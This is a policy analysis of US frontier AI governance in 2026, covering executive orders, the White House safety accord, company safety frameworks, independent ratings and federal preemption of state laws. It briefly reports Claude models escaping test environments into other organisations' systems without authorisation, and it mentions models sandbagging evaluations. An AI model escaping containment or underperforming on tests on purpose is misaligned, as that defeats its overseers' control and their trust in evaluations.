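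The framework begins when a company is preparing to share a model with outsiders, so a government review before release would come too late to prevent incidents during the company's own earlier tests. Some of 2026's most alarming incidents happened at that stage. Anthropic, for example, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

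### The September order and accord

Trump signed two documents about "super intelligence" on 29 September, and only one of them concerns safety. The other, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) explains in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump also called on Congress to write the term into law. By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

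The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
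2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord covers more than Order 14409 because it deals with biological and chemical threats and applies during training, when a model might already escape from a test environment. The third layer resembles the audit in Illinois, but the accord's reported terms include nothing like the Illinois rules on timing, auditors' independence, publication and fines.

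The companies' promises are voluntary, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The promises could still gain legal force if a large developer copied the four layers into its California safety framework.

Five of the six companies in Trump's accord, all but xAI, had made similar promises in 2023. That year the Biden administration collected commitments to internal and external security testing before release, first from seven companies and then from the eight in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The committee of directors is a more substantial addition, because it makes particular directors responsible for acting on bad news.

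Even those who welcomed the accord viewed it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), but he named no members.

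### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the *Lawfare* essay *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) calls the administration's arrangements following Order 14409 a "de facto AI model licensing system", even though the order disclaims any mandatory licence. Which description is right depends on whether one looks at what the law required of companies or what happened to them.

| Measure | What it involved for developers | Legally binding on them? |
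| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Reporting on training, security and test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| CAISI agreements (from 2024) | Giving testers access to models before release | No duty to sign |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Giving the government up to 30 days' access | No |
| Export-control directive (June 2026) | Anthropic taking two models offline | Yes |
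| GPT-5.6 request (June 2026) | OpenAI limiting its first release to approved partners | No published legal order |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Setting up controls, audits and board oversight | No |

A licensing system normally has an authority that decides who may do something and a penalty for going ahead without its approval. In June, officials decided who could use GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had seen from Anthropic's experience a couple of weeks earlier what could happen if the government objected to a model. A company in that position might reasonably treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this to Gao as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. TechTarget also questions whether review is voluntary for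 companies that hold or want federal contracts.

The comparison with licensing is imperfect, though. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a decision on the application and usually a right of appeal. Here a developer has no form to file and no legal duty to ask first. Order 14409 also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. This arrangement might be easier than a formal licence for a company with good relations in Washington, but much worse for one that had quarrelled with the White House.

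"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it exaggerates the government's control over the industry as a whole. Officials have shown that they can hold back particular models from particular companies. Nothing published shows that they review every frontier model, or that a developer who ignored the framework would always face consequences.

### Secret criteria and the missing statute

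Critics object first to the secrecy. According to Conner, the administration still had not released the framework in mid-October. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a participating company could share its models with other governments. The last question matters to allied testers such as the UK AISI.

Smaller developers object on more commercial grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The largest companies saw a draft of the rules and discussed it with officials. Start-ups that weren't invited can't plan for the tests because they haven't seen the rules.

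One can reasonably argue for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a public list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do deceptively badly on it. The order does let agencies share their assessments with developers where appropriate. But the argument for secrecy covers only the test questions and perhaps the threshold. It doesn't explain why the White House withheld an unclassified framework, which could presumably set out how a company applies, who decides and how long the decision takes.

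Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting, asking for the criteria and questioning the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. Gao reports that they wanted clear rules from Congress in place of the White House's changing instructions. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the House's bipartisan bill, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Order 14409 gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and doesn't name CAISI.

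The administration replies that cooperation works better than regulation. Order 14409 credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the September event the vice president also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Speed supports the administration's case, since the government restricted Anthropic's models about two months after the Mythos announcement and Congress rarely passes anything that fast. However, the administration's most forceful action used a compulsory power under export law, which is hard to cite as a success for voluntary cooperation.

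Without a statute, early access could also end as abruptly as Biden's reporting duty did. Trump might end it himself, since he already changed his mind between 2025 and 2026. The signatories of the accord have partly addressed this risk. They committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and they accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

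### Models that anyone can download

The August framework covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's service. Administration advisers told companies at the meeting that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, according to two people cited by Gao.

Exempting open models is strange, because a check before release is more valuable for them than for closed models. If officials discover a danger in a closed model after release, they can press the company to switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Once an open model's weights are public, people can keep copies on their own computers and remove the safeguards.

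Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models. They argue that such models increase competition and help defenders, and that tight rules would leave the market to a few closed developers. Those are reasons for caution, but a confidential test lasting up to 30 days is a much smaller burden than a ban. A better defence of the exemption is that American officials have little power over foreign developers, so testing only American open models would leave much of the problem unaddressed. The words "for now" suggest that the administration may reconsider the exemption.

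### Who controls the testers

The newest objection concerns CAISI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, so White House involvement began around the time of the Mythos announcement.

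On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and raises concerns about that independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

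The administration has a practical case for the change. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, which plainly existed when three people were leading the government's AI policy. Testers who work close to the president may also get a faster response when they find something dangerous.

But the same White House wants American companies to release models quickly and negotiates with them over when they may do so. If its staff also supervise the tests, they could press the testers to approve a favoured company's model or to find fault with a rival's. Outside researchers could detect this more easily if the centre published its findings, because they could compare them with their own. The research is unpublished and the NSA's benchmarks are classified, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because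 its developer had fallen out of favour.

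## The case that American companies lead through their own safety rules

The state laws make developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, but several American companies had written such documents before any law required one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and to METR itself, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic adopted the first framework that September, more than two years before California's law took effect. On this view, American companies lead and lawmakers have mostly followed. The detail in the frameworks supports this case better than the companies' commitment to them does, because the companies have since loosened the most important promise they made.

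### How a framework works

In a framework, a company promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets one of its capability thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

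Staff then test whether a model has reached the threshold. A test can easily understate the danger if the testers don't elicit the model's best performance. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best one.

The weapons threshold calls for several safeguards. Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen for dangerous requests and answers, and exempts only trusted users. It also pays outsiders who find ways around these defences, and it protects the model's weights against theft.

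At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main levels of capability. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

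Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It is vaguer about who decides. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

The hardest threshold to define concerns the automation of AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, capabilities might improve too fast for anyone to test them properly. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely.

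Doubling is more demanding than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling the number of productive researchers might not achieve that, so the company measures progress by capabilities rather than staff productivity.

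### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

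No government could enforce these commitments, so how companies followed through is a fair test of what they do voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have frameworks. The signatories also included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. As of June 2026, Z.ai had no published framework and Mistral lacked a full one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is evidence that American companies lead, at least in publishing frameworks, but companies have done much worse on the promise to stop.

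### What the companies loosened and tightened

OpenAI relaxed its rules in April 2025. It had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

The Hugging Face hack made OpenAI more cautious. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The company had also greatly expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority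 alarm about it is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. No American statute required these expensive steps, although the company took them only after the hack.

The slowdown was also short. OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. It strengthened the model's protections before the release and planned to limit its most advanced cyber features to a group of testers before allowing wider defensive use. The company has promised to revise its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

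Anthropic made the most important change. Its 2024 policy promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, sets out the plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do. It separately lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

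Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor that has one, or soon will, can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

In return, Anthropic committed to disclosing more. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research organisation GovAI welcomes the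 added transparency and argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 update tightened security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approach a danger threshold.

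Those pledges were central to the original idea. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains that a rule against training a model without certain safeguards was meant to make companies develop those safeguards urgently. If a company can go ahead without them, a missed safety deadline no longer has to delay a product.

### How independent raters score them

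For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies. They used evidence up to 3 June, including companies' survey answers, on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
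| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B– |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American-owned) | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C– |
| Z.ai | China | D– | 0.88 | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D– | 0.87 | D– |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

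American-owned companies take the top four places, but xAI scores below two Chinese companies. The claim that American developers lead therefore applies to only three or four of them. Those leaders also do not do well by the panel's absolute standard. In the institute's two-page summary, no company gets more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

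The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry, so its grades may be harsher than another panel's. This matters less for the ranking, because a generally severe panel would lower every company's grade. Small gaps, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba, are not meaningful.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. In SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Those scores predate the 2026 rewrites, and they don't show whether a company follows its framework.

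The Chinese companies' results partly reflect Chinese law. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credits binding rules on content labels and incident reporting for Chinese companies' stronger basic accountability on some indicators. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had published a framework, so the 2026 panel attributed their framework ratings largely to regulation.

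Mistral's last place counts against the idea that strict law produces safe companies. But Mistral is only one European company, and the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU could fine developers under its rules for general-purpose models, so a later edition will be a better test.

The index also leaves out Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. The reduction was modest, but the method suits an open-weight model because restoring the missing knowledge would require further training. Chinese companies evidently take voluntary precautions, and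 an index built largely around published policies could miss some of them.

### Companies marking their own work

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is for a company to judge itself. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed an unredacted version of the risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures.

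METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in the amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic deserves credit for concluding this before the evidence was conclusive, since figures on past progress would show a dangerous acceleration too late. However, the public can't check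 the forecasts it relied on.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold in April and July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. That is sensible, because such a trend needn't lead to runaway progress. Still, a regulator would not normally let a company redefine a safety threshold as the company approaches it.

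METR's involvement partly answers the criticism that companies assess their own safety. Its reviewers saw confidential data and publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. But Anthropic could redact what they published, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, by reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Unlike the audit in Illinois, this requirement lasts only as long as Anthropic's board keeps it.

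### Speed and the turn to law

Companies reply that voluntary rules adapt faster than statutes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI added a monitoring requirement for Astra after determining that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. By comparison, California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and only the legislature can amend that definition.

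This is a good reason to let developers choose technical details, such as which detectors to run, but not to let them decide whether they ever have to stop. They can loosen a promise just as quickly when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits his account, but the retreat from pause pledges fits a race in the other direction, where each company's restraint depends on everyone else's and none has to go first.

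Laws can require companies with weaker safety practices to do what the better ones already do. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a Frontier Model Transparency Framework to legislators, which would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card. It would also have banned false statements about compliance and protected whistleblowers. California enacted rules on all of these subjects that September. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since experts commissioned by Governor Newsom had recommended transparency a month earlier.

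Companies can keep their voluntary commitments separate from the documents they write to comply with the law, which complicates turning those commitments into legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the requirements of California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its wider internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with California's requirements. California's rule that companies must follow their published frameworks may therefore not cover their most ambitious promises, although the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to those promises.

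Anthropic, the highest-rated developer, doesn't think voluntary rules are enough. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation on risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside companies. He also wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the overall pace of frontier development. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which would weaken its main reason for refusing to promise to stop on its own.

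## The case that leading means light regulation under one national rule

The Trump administration, many Republican legislators and part of the AI industry want much lighter regulation than Amodei does. They think a country leads by building the best AI and selling it to the rest of the world. On this view, heavy or conflicting rules endanger American leadership, so Congress should replace state laws with one light national standard.

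Trump set out much of this argument in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The wider case has four premises: differing state laws are costly, regulation slows innovation, China gains from American delay, and existing law already covers most harms.

### The cost of differing state laws

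According to the order, state regulation is "by definition" a patchwork of 50 regimes and is especially hard on start-ups. This argument has some merit, because much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. A small firm that sells software for screening job applicants in 20 states might have to write 20 different notices. States are also enacting more AI-related laws. S&P Global cites a count of 145 in 2025, over 50% more than the year before.

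That count is a poor measure of how states regulate frontier developers, because only two of the three state frontier laws date from 2025. The words "by definition" are also wrong, since states can copy each other, and California, New York and Illinois largely did. These laws' main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the point about start-ups barely applies.

The order doesn't estimate what the patchwork costs. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in Colorado because of its 2024 AI law. But the state replaced that law before it took effect, so nobody could measure its cost. The frontier laws probably add mostly legal costs, plus an auditor's fee in Illinois, because the leading developers already published safety frameworks. Compliance costs of, say, $5 million a year would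 be at most 1% of a covered company's revenue.

Trump also objects that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. S&P Global quotes a letter in which Representatives Evans and Langworthy call New York a "de facto national regulator". This objection is as much about democracy as cost, since people in Ohio didn't elect New York's legislators. Winning a lawsuit on these grounds is harder. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law on meat sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere.

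The cost of a patchwork of state laws is a good reason to want one national rule, but it doesn't support making that rule light, because a strict federal law that replaced the state laws would remove the patchwork just as well.

### Whether regulation slows innovation

Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance, at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, attacked the EU's "excessive" safety rules for stifling innovation and said the United States would go its own way. The paper calls the criticism valid. It says the United States has the world's leading AI ecosystem, with China a distant second, France sixth and Germany eighth.

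The EU's duties for general-purpose models can't explain that ranking, because they began to apply five months after the paper came out. Older European rules, such as those on data protection, may have held companies back, and differences in investment may have too. A ranking can't separate their effects.

The American evidence covers less than a year. S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026, and Californian developers have kept releasing more capable models. The law didn't stop them, though it may have slowed them somewhat. How much regulation slows innovation depends heavily on the rule. S.B. 53 has no waiting period, so a company can release a model on the day it publishes the required documents. S.B. 1047 would have been more likely to slow developers, because its duties applied before training began.

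Safety rules might even help the industry if they prevent an accident that would turn the public against AI. Although the Stimson paper criticizes Europe, it argues that the United States needs meaningful safeguards because public trust will speed up the adoption of American systems. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much trust a safety law would create.

### Competition with China

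The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". If AI brings military and economic power, a lead of even a few months could matter, and any American delay that China doesn't match would shorten that lead. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on development, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

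None of the three state frontier laws imposes a moratorium. Anyone using Johnson's argument against them would have to show that they delay American models enough to matter. The federal government itself held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in June, so the administration evidently accepts that some security risks justify a delay. The remaining dispute is over which risks do and who decides.

Some safety duties also help the United States compete with China. Each of the three state laws makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights, and a Chinese company that stole those weights could save months of work.

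China also regulates AI. The Stimson paper describes its system as strict and centralised on safety but looser on innovation, and says the country was catching up despite these rules. This is good evidence that binding safety rules don't automatically make a country fall behind. But they could still slow a country down, because China might have moved faster without them, and a follower can copy what the leader has to discover.

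### What existing law covers

In September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, Roll Call reports. A House task force had made a more careful version of this argument in December 2024. It proposed that each agency apply existing laws in its own field and identify where AI needs new ones. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would oversee medical AI.

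Existing law works well for familiar harms in familiar industries. Fraud, for example, is still a crime when the criminal writes the message with a chatbot. Existing law can also reach frontier developers, as the export-control directive to Anthropic and the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI show.

General-purpose models are used across industries, however, and the Stimson paper faults the task force for neglecting the risks common to all of them. An agency that approves medical devices has no obvious reason to check whether a chatbot can break into a power company's systems. Criminal law and lawsuits mostly apply after harm has occurred. They give a company reasons to be careful but don't generally require it to test a model before release or tell officials what it found.

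Much existing law is state law, including the public nuisance doctrine in California's case against OpenAI. A broad ban on state regulation could remove some of the protection this premise relies on.

### From deregulation to preemption

The policy began with Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. CSIS reports that the plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It recommends that agencies limit AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI laws interfere with the FCC's work.

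Yet the same plan includes a good deal of safety work. Its goals are to "build an AI evaluations ecosystem" and to put the government "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". It also calls for research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness. CSIS notes that state bills share these goals, and that the administration has given few details of how it will pursue them. The administration can take severe risks seriously and still oppose the state laws, because it wants the government to study the risks without placing new duties on companies.

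Congress had meanwhile considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of Trump's agenda, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it, as Dunne recounts. According to EPIC, a privacy group, 40 attorneys general and hundreds of legislators had opposed the moratorium. Senators who voted to remove it could still support preemption as part of a national standard, because the moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting a federal safety law in their place.

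Republicans were promoting preemption again by November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. That attempt also failed, and three weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It gave agencies the following tasks:

| Task | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Attorney general set it up on 9 January |
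| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Still unpublished in late April |
| Notice denying some broadband money to states on that list | 11 March | Guidance on the money still pending in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI rules | 11 March | Draft open for comment from 1 July |
| FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Cannot fall due before the list appears |
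| Recommendations to Congress for a national law | None | White House published them on 20 March |

The Commerce Department's list must include any law that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. This is the order's clearest basis for listing the state frontier laws, because they mostly require disclosure.

The March recommendations ask Congress to override burdensome state laws and set a light national standard. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The recommendations could not, under the order, propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions don't bind the task force or the agencies that control federal grants, although the White House has said it wouldn't target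 laws that protect children.

### The Colorado case

The task force's first court fight was over discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law regulated AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring. Trump's order singled out the law, claiming that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another firm, Proskauer, thinks this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down.

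The court never decided whether the law was constitutional. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, but Colorado's attorney general had agreed to this because the legislature was already planning a rewrite, LexBlog explains. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It drops the bias audits and a provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The remaining duties are mainly to document automated decisions and tell consumers about them.

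Dunne credits Trump's order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but this overstates the order's role in Colorado. Polis, a Democrat who had supported the ten-year moratorium, invited changes to the state's law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the order. However, the lawsuit may well have affected what the rewritten law left out.

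The FTC's draft could lead to more such cases. In it, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replies that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In late November, the article still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's arguments as something to watch.

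### Broadband money and phone calls

The order would deny states with "onerous" AI laws access to about $21 billion from a $42.45 billion federal programme that extends broadband to places without it. The $21 billion is available for purposes other than building networks. In March the agency in charge postponed its guidance on who could have the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Six months later, senators from both parties were still pressing for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

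California's experience suggests what such a condition might look like. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the administration offered the state $1.42 billion from the same programme if it agreed not to enforce its broadband laws, including its net neutrality rules, for 14 years. That condition does not cover AI laws, but it shows that the administration will use the programme to change state policy.

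A threat can change legislators' votes even if it isn't carried out. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a Missouri bill to make the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for harm those systems cause met resistance because the state might lose $900 million.

Direct pressure on Republican states had a clearer effect on frontier rules. In February, the White House's one-sentence memo to Utah legislators, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called a Republican's bill on transparency and child safety "unfixable". Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said states should lead on AI policy. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Utah's session ended on 6 March without the bill becoming law.

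Republicans in two other states, Nebraska and Tennessee, proposed transparency rules similar to those in California and New York, but both bills were narrowed to cover only chatbots after White House officials intervened, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee that he had changed his bill after a phone call that morning. The White House lobbied at least six Republican-controlled states, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PYMNTS.

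Some of these bills might have failed anyway, as many do. But Yager's account is direct evidence that the White House removed frontier rules from a bill. The pressure worked best on legislators who had reason to care what a Republican president thought of them. It did not stop Illinois, which Democrats controlled.

### Waiting for Congress

The states mainly reply that they are acting because Congress hasn't. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Illinois audit law passed almost unanimously. The White House wants states to hold off in almost all cases until a federal framework passes, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports, but it can't say when that will be. In September the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso,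 told reporters he didn't expect an AI bill to get to a vote.

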